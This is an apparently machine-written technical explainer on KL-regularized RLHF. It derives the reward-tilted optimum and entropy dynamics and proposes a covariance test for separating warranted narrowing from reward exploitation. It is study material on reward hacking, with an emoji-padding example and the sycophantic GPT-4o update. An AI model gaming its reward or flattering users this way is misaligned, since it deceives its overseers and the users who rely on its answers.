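# Telling legitimate sharpening from reward exploitation in KL-regularized RLHF

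## How RLHF narrows outputs, and why that raises suspicion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a second model that predicts which response a person would pick, and then train the language model to give responses that score well under the second model. The trained model usually gives a narrower range of outputs than before. Some practitioners take this narrowing as a sign that the language model is exploiting errors in the second model. Sometimes they are right, but narrowing has other causes, including successful training.

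*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this narrowing with a request for a joke about coffee. Five separate requests return the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A model with a 55% chance of telling that joke would tell it five times in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true chance is probably higher. This repetition doesn't show whether the joke is better than other jokes the model could tell, or whether training went wrong. The model can still produce other jokes. When the prompt asks for five jokes with a probability for each, it returns five different ones, about espresso shots, a latte in therapy and sad coffee.

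### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers first fine-tune it on prompts paired with good human-written responses. This supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and keep to a format. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, written π0. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response y to a prompt x, and π(y|x) is its probability. Supervised fine-tuning can itself make responses less diverse, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so anyone who compares the final policy with the pretrained model may blame reinforcement learning for narrowing that happened earlier.

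Next, annotators compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the longer answer, but the label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The annotator may have chosen it for the name or for the polite caution, and a model that learns from such labels may pick up either.

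Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score r(x, y). They commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that emits a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing r to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only score differences matter, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the fit exactly as good. Annotators also have no label for a tie, a limitation Roitman (2026) mentions in the chapter of questions for engineers in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Annotators who find two jokes equally funny still pick one, and unless their picks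 happen to split evenly, the fitted model will tend to score one joke higher.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model. The algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so, in small steps. The objective is to maximize

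E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

- π is the policy in training. E is the average over training prompts x and over the responses y that π gives to them.
- r is the proxy reward, the reward model's score. It stands in for the true reward V, the quality people actually want, which does not appear in the objective at all.
- KL(π‖π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over π's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that were rare under π0.
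- β is the KL weight, the price of each unit of divergence. A smaller β means stronger optimization, and some formulas use λ = 1/β instead. (Liu and colleagues write τ for β.)

The KL penalty is there because reward models have errors, which a policy can exploit if it drifts far from π0. The same penalty protects diversity less than one might expect. Suppose π0 tells twenty coffee jokes with equal probability and training leaves one. The probability of that joke rises from 1/20 to 1, so the divergence is log 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Roitman puts the healthy range during training at 3 to 10 and the default KL weight β at 0.05. With these figures, complete collapse incurs a penalty of 0.15 units of reward, and its divergence is at the bottom of the healthy range. The exact maximizer of the objective, called the reward-tilted optimum, is proportional to π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β),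 so a small β turns small differences in score into large differences in probability.

### Measuring how narrow a policy is

Ordinary quality checks miss narrowing because they grade outputs one at a time. A grader who sees each joke separately would give five copies of a good joke five good scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the reward improves, the divergence stabilizes, and every output scores well, but the collapse appears only when someone looks at many outputs together.

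Entropy is the most direct measure. For a prompt x it is −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), summed over all possible responses y. The twenty equally likely jokes have an entropy of 3.0 nats, and the single remaining joke has 0. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so people sample responses and average −log π(y|x), or they record the entropy of each next-token choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of post-training failures, identifies entropy collapse by a fall in entropy from 0.4 to below 0.05 together with identical generations.

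Entropy can miss this narrowing because it counts a new wording as a new output. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a story about a bear, they got three texts that all begin with an old bear ambling through mist or forest, along a path it has walked for fifteen or twenty years. The different wording keeps the entropy up, but most readers would say these are the same story.

Another common measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. The ratio is one fifth for a pool of five copies of the coffee joke. Roitman, however, tells engineers to track unique trigrams per response, which misses repetition across responses. Each copy of the joke gets a perfect score because no run of three words repeats within it. The per-response count does catch text that loops. Both versions also vary with length, since longer texts reuse common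 phrases.

Embedding similarity works better for the bear example. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the average cosine similarity between pairs roughly measures how close the responses are in meaning. How well this works depends on the embedding model. Five different coffee jokes may get similar vectors because they are all about coffee. Two solutions to an equation that differ in a minus sign will very likely get similar vectors too, even though at most one of them is right.

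Where a checker exists, one can count distinct correct answers instead. A request to name a US state has fifty correct answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that direct prompting repeatedly produced California and Texas. The count depends heavily on sample size, because a state with a 1% chance per draw has only a 63% chance of appearing in a hundred draws. For poems, there is no list of correct answers to count against. Pass@k, a related measure, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. It shows whether a model can still produce a correct answer, but it can be the same for a model that gives one correct answer and a model that gives forty different ones.

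Any of these measures can be computed for one prompt or over many, and the results can differ widely. If a model always gives the same correct answer to each of a hundred factual questions, and no two questions share an answer, its entropy is zero within each prompt but log 100, or 4.6 nats, over the pooled outputs. A model that answers all hundred with the same refusal has zero entropy both within prompts and over the pool. The pooled entropy equals the average entropy within prompts plus the mutual information between prompt and output, which is the amount by which the output depends on the prompt. Pooled entropy can therefore stay constant even as the model settles on a single answer for each prompt. Outputs can also become more alike across prompts while staying varied within each one, as when every reply opens with the same compliment and then continues in varied ways.

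The objective scores the policy separately on each prompt, so it can explain a loss of diversity among responses to the same prompt. An opening phrase that appears in responses to unrelated prompts needs a different explanation, such as a deliberate house style or a feature that the reward model overvalues.

### Goodhart's law and the low-diversity alarm

The suspicion of narrowed policies goes back to Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example of the South African president, suppose the reward model has learned that advice to check recent sources wins comparisons. Optimizing the policy for this score may improve it at first, because careful answers do tend to be better. With further optimization, the policy adds the advice even to its answers to arithmetic questions.

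Reward-model overoptimization is an example of this law in RLHF. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves on the proxy even for fresh prompts, but those improvements no longer serve the true goal. The training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluations rise, peak and then decline, so the run looks healthy to anyone watching only the reward.

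Lambert's main case is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that shipped on April 25, 2025 and lasted three days. The new training signal included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, and it outweighed the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. The model did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in A/B tests. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and the released model validated nearly anything a user told it. Counting distinct outputs might well not have revealed the problem, since a model can agree with everyone in many different ways.

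Still, overoptimized models often do repeat themselves. Lambert describes early chat models that overused stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedged, and in extreme cases repeated one word over and over. This makes sense, because if a pattern earns more reward than it deserves, the policy gains by using it everywhere. Engineers therefore watch diversity, as current guidance recommends. Roitman's guide lists a drop in unique n-grams as a signal of reward hacking (another name for exploitation), along with steadily growing length, a divergence above 15, and a reward that rises while the win rate against the earlier model stays flat. His recovery plan is to roll back to the last clean checkpoint and double β. An engineer who acted on the n-gram signal alone could undo a good run. The guide also lists entropy collapse separately from reward hacking, with premature convergence as the likely cause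 and a larger entropy bonus as the fix.

Exploitation narrows outputs, but narrowing is weak evidence of exploitation because runs that don't exploit the reward model often narrow too. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites a study in which RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning and still reduced output diversity substantially. If, hypothetically, one run in five exploits its reward model, and 95% of those runs narrow along with 80% of the others, then a narrowed run has a 23% chance of being an exploiting one, compared with 20% before anyone measured its diversity.

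Several works distinguish narrowing from reward exploitation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the collapse of the output distribution as a separate problem from a wrong reward. If training maximizes reward alone and one response is best, the optimal policy gives that response probability 1, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *What Broke & Why* places entropy collapse and reward hacking in different families of failure, and identifies hacking by a divergence between the reward and an independent measure of quality.

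As a working rule, *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped improving, because entropy should fall as a policy grows confident in useful behaviour. This rule avoids flagging healthy runs, but it would also miss exploitation, where the training reward is still rising. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, calls entropy signals for agents "descriptive rather than normative", which seems about right for language-model policies in general.

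### Four causes of narrowing

We can classify narrowing by its effect on the true reward V. In warranted sharpening, the policy concentrates on outputs that are better by V. A model that used to output "Jacob Zuma" a third of the time and now always outputs "Cyril Ramaphosa" has lost only entropy. For the coffee joke, warranted sharpening would mean that people really do find the mugging funnier than the alternatives.

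In coverage loss, a model stops producing some outputs that are as good as the ones it keeps. Average quality does not fall, so a user notices the loss only when asking for several outputs, such as ten jokes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned policies often settle on a few of many solutions that earn the same or nearly the same reward. The training algorithm can cause this even when the reward is not at fault. PPO typically stops crediting an increase in a token's probability beyond about 20% per update, which lets a token at 1% rise to roughly 1.2% and holds back rare tokens more than common ones. *What Broke & Why* attributes the common form of entropy collapse to this symmetric limit and recommends a looser upper limit of 28%. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) collects other proposed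 causes in model architecture and training dynamics, and proposes another, variance that accumulates over long training.

A noise-driven choice is a confident preference among equally good outputs that rests on error or chance in the proxy reward. It arises from near ties, pairs whose true rewards differ by less than the reward model's error. Perhaps a few more annotators happened to pick the mugging joke, the reward model scored it slightly higher, and optimization amplified the difference. Zhang and colleagues offer a more systematic explanation, that annotators are biased toward familiar text. Noise-driven choice concerns why this joke survived, so it often occurs alongside coverage loss, which concerns what happened to the others.

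Exploitation means that further optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. It is the only case in which the training curve shows progress but the policy doesn't improve. The mugging joke, for example, ends with a coffee-cup emoji. If the reward model overvalued emoji, the policy might next add three of them, then drop the joke's setup to make room for more, and the score would rise at each step.

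One policy can show all four at once. It may name the right president every time, tell only one of the twenty coffee jokes it used to tell, favor that joke because of a handful of labels, and open each reply with a compliment that the reward model scores too highly. A single verdict on the whole model would therefore be wrong about much of its behavior.

An investigation can start by calculating how far the policy would narrow if the reward were perfect, because narrowing within that amount is no evidence of a fault. It then needs a definition of exploitation strict enough to test, some knowledge of how past runs behaved, a search for near ties, and a comparison of the trained policy with its computed optimum. Examining the inside of the reward model takes more effort, as does collecting scores from an independent evaluator, a judge of quality that training did not use as its reward. Retraining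 with a changed reward or penalty takes the most effort, so it comes last. The sections below follow this order.

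## Working out how far a perfect reward would narrow the policy

If the reward model makes no errors, then r = V for every response, and any rise in the proxy reward is a rise in the true reward. The policy then has no errors to exploit, but it can still narrow. For a given prompt, the reference policy, the rewards and the KL weight β determine how much it narrows, and anyone who knows all three can calculate the entropy to expect.

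### The optimum of the objective

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. With λ = 1/β as before, define the policy

π_λ(y) = π0(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ π0(y)·exp(λ·r(y))

This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(λ) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To see that no other policy does better, take any policy π and expand its divergence from π_λ. Since log π_λ(y) = log π0(y) + λ·r(y) − log Z(λ),

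KL(π‖π_λ) = KL(π‖π0) − λ·E[r] + log Z(λ)

where E averages over π's own responses. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z(λ) − β·KL(π‖π_λ)

The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right, the first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π = π_λ. So the reward-tilted policy π_λ is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and also concludes from it that if a model can represent only some distributions, maximizing the objective means getting as close as possible to π_λ, as measured by KL(π‖π_λ).

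The rewards affect the policy only through the product λ·r, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

### Comparing two responses

Dividing the optimum's probability for one response by its probability for another cancels Z(λ). What remains is

log(π_λ(y1)/π_λ(y2)) = log(π0(y1)/π0(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2))/β

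This is convenient in practice because one can check a pair of responses without knowing anything about the others. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that maximizing the objective often reduces diversity, even with perfect optimization and unlimited compute.

If two responses are equally likely under π0 but have different rewards, their probability ratio becomes exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β), which grows exponentially with the reward gap. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus gives the same exponential separation.

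Suppose 55% of people prefer one coffee joke to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the jokes' reward scores is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would tell the two jokes in the ratio 55 to 45, matching people's preferences. With β = 0.05, the default in Roitman's guide, the optimal policy raises those odds to the twentieth power, making the preferred joke about 55 times as probable as the other. The policy therefore almost always chooses the preferred joke over the other, even though the reward model has correctly scored it as only slightly better.

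When two responses have equal rewards, the second term in the log-ratio is zero, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had under π0, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy gives one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimum, however weak the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they define a distribution as "multimodal" only if all high-reward responses have high probability. By that definition, a policy can be collapsed without having changed. But optimizing this objective should not narrow the policy among responses with exactly equal rewards.

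When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more probable under the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example where the more familiar response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under π0, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally probable in the optimum when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the more probable response in their simulation changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A small change in β can therefore change which response is most probable, even when the reward model stays the same.

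Their simplest experiment with a language model doesn't quite fit their explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and everything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. But the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of correctly formatted 1s to correctly formatted 2s. Unless the base model almost never produced a 2, these runs narrowed the policy much further than the optimum would, and any run that settled on 2 favored the number the optimum makes less likely. The experiment is good evidence that training collapses onto one of several equally rewarded answers, but weaker evidence that the objective causes the collapse.

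### When entropy falls and when it rises

The same method extends from pairs to whole distributions. Differentiating π_λ(y) with respect to λ gives π_λ(y)·(r(y) − E[r]), so the average of any fixed function f of the response changes at the rate

dE[f]/dλ = Cov(r, f)

Here and below, every average, variance and covariance is under the current optimum π_λ. Three results follow.

- Setting f = r gives dE[r]/dλ = Var(r), so stronger optimization always raises the average reward unless all responses are tied.
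- The divergence from the reference policy is KL = λ·E[r] − log Z(λ). The derivative of log Z(λ) is E[r], which cancels against part of the first term, leaving **dKL/dλ = λ·Var(r)**.
- The entropy is H = −E[log π0] − KL. Setting f = log π0 for the first part gives **dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log π0) − λ·Var(r)**.

The first two results may explain why average reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, list this pattern, which an earlier study found, as unexplained by their own theory. If the variance of the reward stays near some constant σ², the average reward rises by λσ² while the divergence grows to λ²σ²/2, so the gain equals σ·√(2·KL). This explanation holds only if the policies reached during training lie close to the family of optima, which is not guaranteed.

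The entropy formula has two parts. The second, −λ·Var(r), can only lower entropy. The first can go either way. If the better responses were already the likelier ones under π0, the covariance is positive and entropy falls faster. If the better responses were rare, the covariance is negative and pushes entropy up, at least to begin with. (The whole expression also equals −Cov(r, log π_λ), so entropy falls exactly when better responses are, on the whole, already the likelier ones under the current policy.)

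The optimum therefore doesn't always concentrate, although the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper could suggest that it does. They don't claim this themselves, and they show settings in which the optimum covers several good responses. For example, suppose a reference policy refuses a harmless request 90% of the time and gives each of two equally good answers 5% of the time. The refusal earns a reward of 0 and each answer earns 1. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by e², or 7.4, before rescaling. The probabilities go from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.55, 0.23, 0.23), and entropy rises from 0.39 to 1.00 nats.

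As β falls further, entropy keeps rising until it peaks at log 3, or 1.10, at β of about 0.35, where the three responses are equally likely. It then falls because the refusal becomes less likely. In the limit, the policy splits evenly between the two answers, with an entropy of 0.69, which is still higher than where it started. The KL divergence from the reference policy grows throughout, even while the policy becomes more diverse, so it doesn't measure narrowing.

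### Four responses and one perfect reward

Sharp narrowing is still easy to produce. For example, a reference policy π0 might choose evenly among four responses whose true rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Because π0 is uniform, the covariance term is zero, so entropy can only fall.

| β | Response 1 (r = 2) | Response 2 (r = 1) | Responses 3 and 4 (r = 0), each | Entropy (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
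| Reference policy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.51 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 | 2.00 |

Setting β = 1 multiplies the four reference probabilities by e², e, 1 and 1, or 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. Dividing each factor by their sum, 12.11, gives the second row. At β = 0.1, the factors are e²⁰, e¹⁰, 1 and 1, and the policy gives the first response about 99,995 times in 100,000. Under the previous section's classification, this sharpening is entirely warranted, even though anyone sampling from the policy would see total collapse. The reward is perfect, average quality has risen from 0.75 almost to its maximum of 2, and no other policy scores higher on the objective at that β.

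How much narrowing is warranted depends heavily on how close the highest rewards are. If the rewards were 2, 2, 0 and 0, entropy could never fall below log 2, or 0.69, because the first two responses would be equally likely at every β. If the rewards were 2, 1.9, 0 and 0, the top two responses would have probabilities of about 73% and 27% at β = 0.1, and the second would fall almost to zero at β = 0.01. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore remove the only good alternative and raise average reward by about 0.03. A perfect reward can thus justify a large loss of diversity for a very small gain in quality.

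All of these figures assume the usual reverse KL penalty, KL(π‖π0). Some training code instead penalizes the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), either on purpose or, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, because of how it estimates the divergence. The optimal policy is then β·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ, just above the highest reward, makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, this policy gives the best response 95% and has an entropy of about 0.25, some 500 times the figure in the table. Tied responses still keep their reference ratio. Calculating how far a run should have narrowed therefore requires knowing which penalty it used.

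### Pass/fail rewards

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier that gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to any other. Dymetman analyzes this case in detail. Let A be the pass rate of the reference policy on the prompt. The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling, so its own pass rate is

μ = A·exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β))

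Equivalently, the log-odds of passing go up by exactly 1/β. At every β, the passing responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another as under the reference policy π0, and so do the failing ones. The optimum is therefore a mixture of two fixed distributions, π0 conditioned on passing and π0 conditioned on failing, and β only sets the proportions. As β goes to 0, the failing part vanishes, leaving π0 conditioned on passing. Sampling from π0 and discarding every response that fails produces this same limiting distribution without any training.

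At a pass rate of μ, the optimum's KL divergence from the reference policy is μ·log(μ/A) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − A)). As μ approaches 1, this rises toward the limiting policy's divergence, log(1/A), but never reaches it.

| Reference pass rate A | Pass rate at β = 0.5 | Pass rate at β = 0.1 | β for a 90% pass rate | KL ceiling, log(1/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 99.5% | 0.15 | 4.61 |
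| 0.1 | 45% | 99.96% | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.995% | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.9995% | no tilt needed | 0.11 |

The effect of a given β depends heavily on how good the reference policy already was, so Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and working back to β. At the small values of β common in practice, the optimum is effectively the reference policy conditioned on passing, unless passing responses are extremely rare.

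Whether entropy falls depends on whether the passing responses are less varied than the reference policy's responses as a whole. On a sum with one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones, the policy should narrow a great deal if responses differ only in the answer. When every reasonable response passes, as with a request to name a US state, the optimum should hardly differ from the reference policy. If π0 mostly names California and Texas, the optimum will too, and an investigator should attribute this to earlier training.

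The ceiling provides a fairly strict check. If the reference policy passes half the time on a prompt, no value of β can justify a divergence above 0.69 nats. A policy that always passes and sits at 3 nats has also concentrated within the passing responses, which doesn't improve the objective. The check has to use each prompt's own pass rate. Suppose half of the prompts have a pass rate of 99% and the other half 1%. The overall pass rate of 50% would give a ceiling of 0.69 nats, but the average of the separate ceilings is 2.31 nats.

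None of this applies if β is 0. The objective is then the pass rate alone, which, as Dymetman points out, is flat across all policies that always pass. A policy that repeats one correct solution scores the same as one that keeps the full variety, so there is no expected amount of narrowing to compare with. Such runs are not unusual. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents a public run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with β = 0 as healthy. The lecture also describes the first work to apply RLHF to language models, which fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust β at each step. In such a run, the β in the configuration file is only a starting value, and the value to use in the formulas is the controller's final one.

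Dymetman warns that even when β is above 0, a real language model may be unable to represent the conditioned distribution, and a small β can then push it toward repeating a few responses that pass.

### When the model's own probability is the reward

A policy can also narrow without any outside judgment of quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study models that train on their own confidence. They define sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses to which it assigns a higher "self-reward", and in their main case the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model, log π0(y). Substituting this for r gives

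π_λ(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is the original model's probabilities cubed and rescaled to sum to 1. If the model gives three responses with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, these would become 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. At β = 0.1, they would become 0.81, 0.19 and 0.005. The training adds no information about which response is right and only concentrates probability on the response that was already most likely.

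Since the reward here is no longer the true reward, quality can rise or fall. By the covariance rule above, average true reward rises with λ when Cov(log π0, V) is positive, meaning that likelier responses tend to be better. Huang and colleagues essentially assume this when they say that a model's likeliest responses can hold "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out. Training for these responses is useful only if decoding can't find them directly, and finding the most probable full response is computationally hard in the worst case. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss that response, though it succeeds when a single response has more than half of the total probability.

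The paper's evidence for the assumption is encouraging, though it comes from tasks with checkable answers. For Phi3.5-Mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, correct solutions had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest log-probability often beat greedy decoding.

The assumption can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over six wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same wording. The wrong response is the most probable one, at 40% against 10% for each of the others. Sharpening at β = 0.5 raises its probability to 91%, so accuracy falls from 60% to 9%.

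Even where likely responses are good, Huang and colleagues' guarantees need two further conditions:

- The first is coverage, meaning that the starting model must produce its most likely response reasonably often. Their coefficient is the average over prompts of 1/π0(y*), where y* is the most likely response. For each prompt this is the number of samples one should expect to draw before y* appears. In the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling responses and evaluating their likelihoods needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to it. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes do better, if the class of models has suitable structure.
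- The second, which applies to the reinforcement-learning version, is a margin. The most likely response must be more probable than every other by some factor 1 + γ. If two responses are almost equally likely, their self-rewards are almost equal too, and training must optimize very precisely before it separates them. The β in their theorem shrinks in proportion to γ.

So "sharpening" in Huang and colleagues' sense describes the direction a policy moves. It is warranted only if the true reward moves the same way, and one has to measure that separately.

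### Should the best policy keep any spread at all?

The calculation so far treats the reward-tilted optimum as what training aims for, but researchers disagree about whether it is also what one should want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that it is, and read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. On this reading, the KL penalty is part of a principled update. The reading also separates choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach a good one, which we need to tell apart when diagnosing narrowing.

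Korbak and co-authors also would not want a language model to produce only the best text, even under a perfect reward. They concede in a footnote that in translation or summarization people may care only about the single best output. But they add that a full distribution can represent a model's uncertainty, and that methods that sample many outputs often do better than picking the single most likely one.

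A version of the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, as *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. One commenter replied that in practice one should often aim for a policy with zero entropy. "The optimal action is not random," they wrote, and the model should pick whatever output looks best given its beliefs. If someone wants ten different samples, the reward should ask for them, for instance by rewarding a solution to the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. Staying close to a distribution of web text seemed to the commenter a poor way to get useful variety. They valued the KL penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

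Another participant disagreed, arguing that we may never be able to give good feedback on goals as complex as telling the truth. If so, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing for bad feedback. A third objected that the paper had not really justified its claim that collapse onto the *best* output is bad, and that anyone who values diversity should include it in the objective. The post's author attributed most of the disagreement to a philosophical difference over whether a language model should be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a probability distribution over texts.

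The objection to the value claim seems right for a single answer under a perfect reward. In the four-response example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives a worse response than it could 39% of the time, and its average reward is 1.45 out of a possible 2. A user who asks one question doesn't benefit from that spread. The appeal to Bayes' rule doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves open how strongly to update. The forum post's derivation treats exp(r) as the probability that a response counts as optimal and sets β to 1. Setting β to 0.05 instead raises that factor to the twentieth power, as though there were twenty independent observations that all gave the same evidence. Korbak and co-authors acknowledge that their view so far gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

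The protection argument is stronger, but it depends on errors in the reward, which the assumption r = V rules out. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what V covers. If V scores one joke at a time, telling the best joke every time is optimal, but such a V leaves out part of what users want when they ask for ten jokes.

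## Deciding what counts as exploitation

A perfect reward and a flawed one can produce exactly the same policy, narrowed almost to a single response. The reward-tilted optimum depends only on the reference policy π0, the proxy reward r and the KL weight β, not on the true reward V. To decide whether a policy exploits its reward, we therefore need some information about V and a definition of exploitation that uses it.

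### The same policy under two truths

The earlier example has four responses that are equally likely under π0, with proxy rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. In the accurate case, the true rewards equal the proxy rewards. In the flawed case, the true rewards are 0.5, 2, 0 and 0. This might happen if the reward model overvalues emoji, response 1 is a coffee joke full of emoji, and response 2 is the joke without them.

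| β | Entropy (nats) | KL from π0 (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward, accurate case | Average true reward, flawed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.39 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, the policy gives response 1 almost every time. No policy could do better in the accurate case, but in the flawed case this policy does worse than the one training started from, and always giving response 2 would score four times as high.

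Entropy, divergence and proxy reward are identical in the two cases at every β. Any test that uses only these quantities, alone or combined, gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Distinct n-grams and embedding similarity also fail, because the responses are the same. A person who reads the responses can tell the cases apart, but only by judging how good the jokes are, which adds information about V.

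### The covariance test

The covariance rule from the previous section holds for any fixed function of the response, including V. As λ = 1/β increases, the average true reward therefore changes at the rate

dE[V]/dλ = **Cov(V, r)**

The covariance is over responses from the current optimal policy. Stronger optimization raises the true reward as long as, among those responses, the ones with higher proxy reward also tend to have higher true reward. With many prompts, one computes the covariance within each prompt and then averages.

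Exploitation can therefore be defined as starting at the largest β at which the covariance is no longer positive but the proxy reward still varies. The second condition matters because the true reward eventually stops rising in the accurate case too. By then, the proxy reward has also stopped rising because the policy has reached the best response.

The proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r), so the true reward gained per unit of proxy reward is

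dE[V]/dE[r] = Cov(V, r)/Var(r)

This is the slope of a regression of V on r over the policy's own responses. In the accurate case it is always 1. In the flawed case it is 0.41 under the reference policy, −0.05 at β = 1, −0.55 at β = 0.5 and about −1.5 at β = 0.1. The slope reaches zero at about β = 1.13, where the average true reward peaks at 0.756.

At β = 1, exploitation has begun in the flawed case, even though the policy keeps three quarters of its original entropy and is still clearly better than the reference policy. The policy becomes worse than the reference only when β falls below 0.43. A covariance calculated once, on samples from π0, would not have shown the change of sign.

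The test describes movement along the family of optima, which a trained policy follows only approximately, since training may, for example, stop early or clip its updates. The covariance over a trained policy's own responses still shows what a slight further tilt toward r would do. But a real update changes weights that all responses share, so it may also move probability in ways the tilt doesn't predict. Estimating the covariance on real samples requires scores from an independent evaluator, which a later section discusses.

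### When the error is unrelated to quality

Write the proxy reward as r = V + X, where X is the error. Suppose that under π0, V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution. The tilt exp(λr) is then the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX), so V and X remain independent under the optimum. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(λv) shifts its mean by λ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. Compared with the reference policy,

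- the average true reward rises by Var(V)/β
- the average error rises by Var(X)/β.

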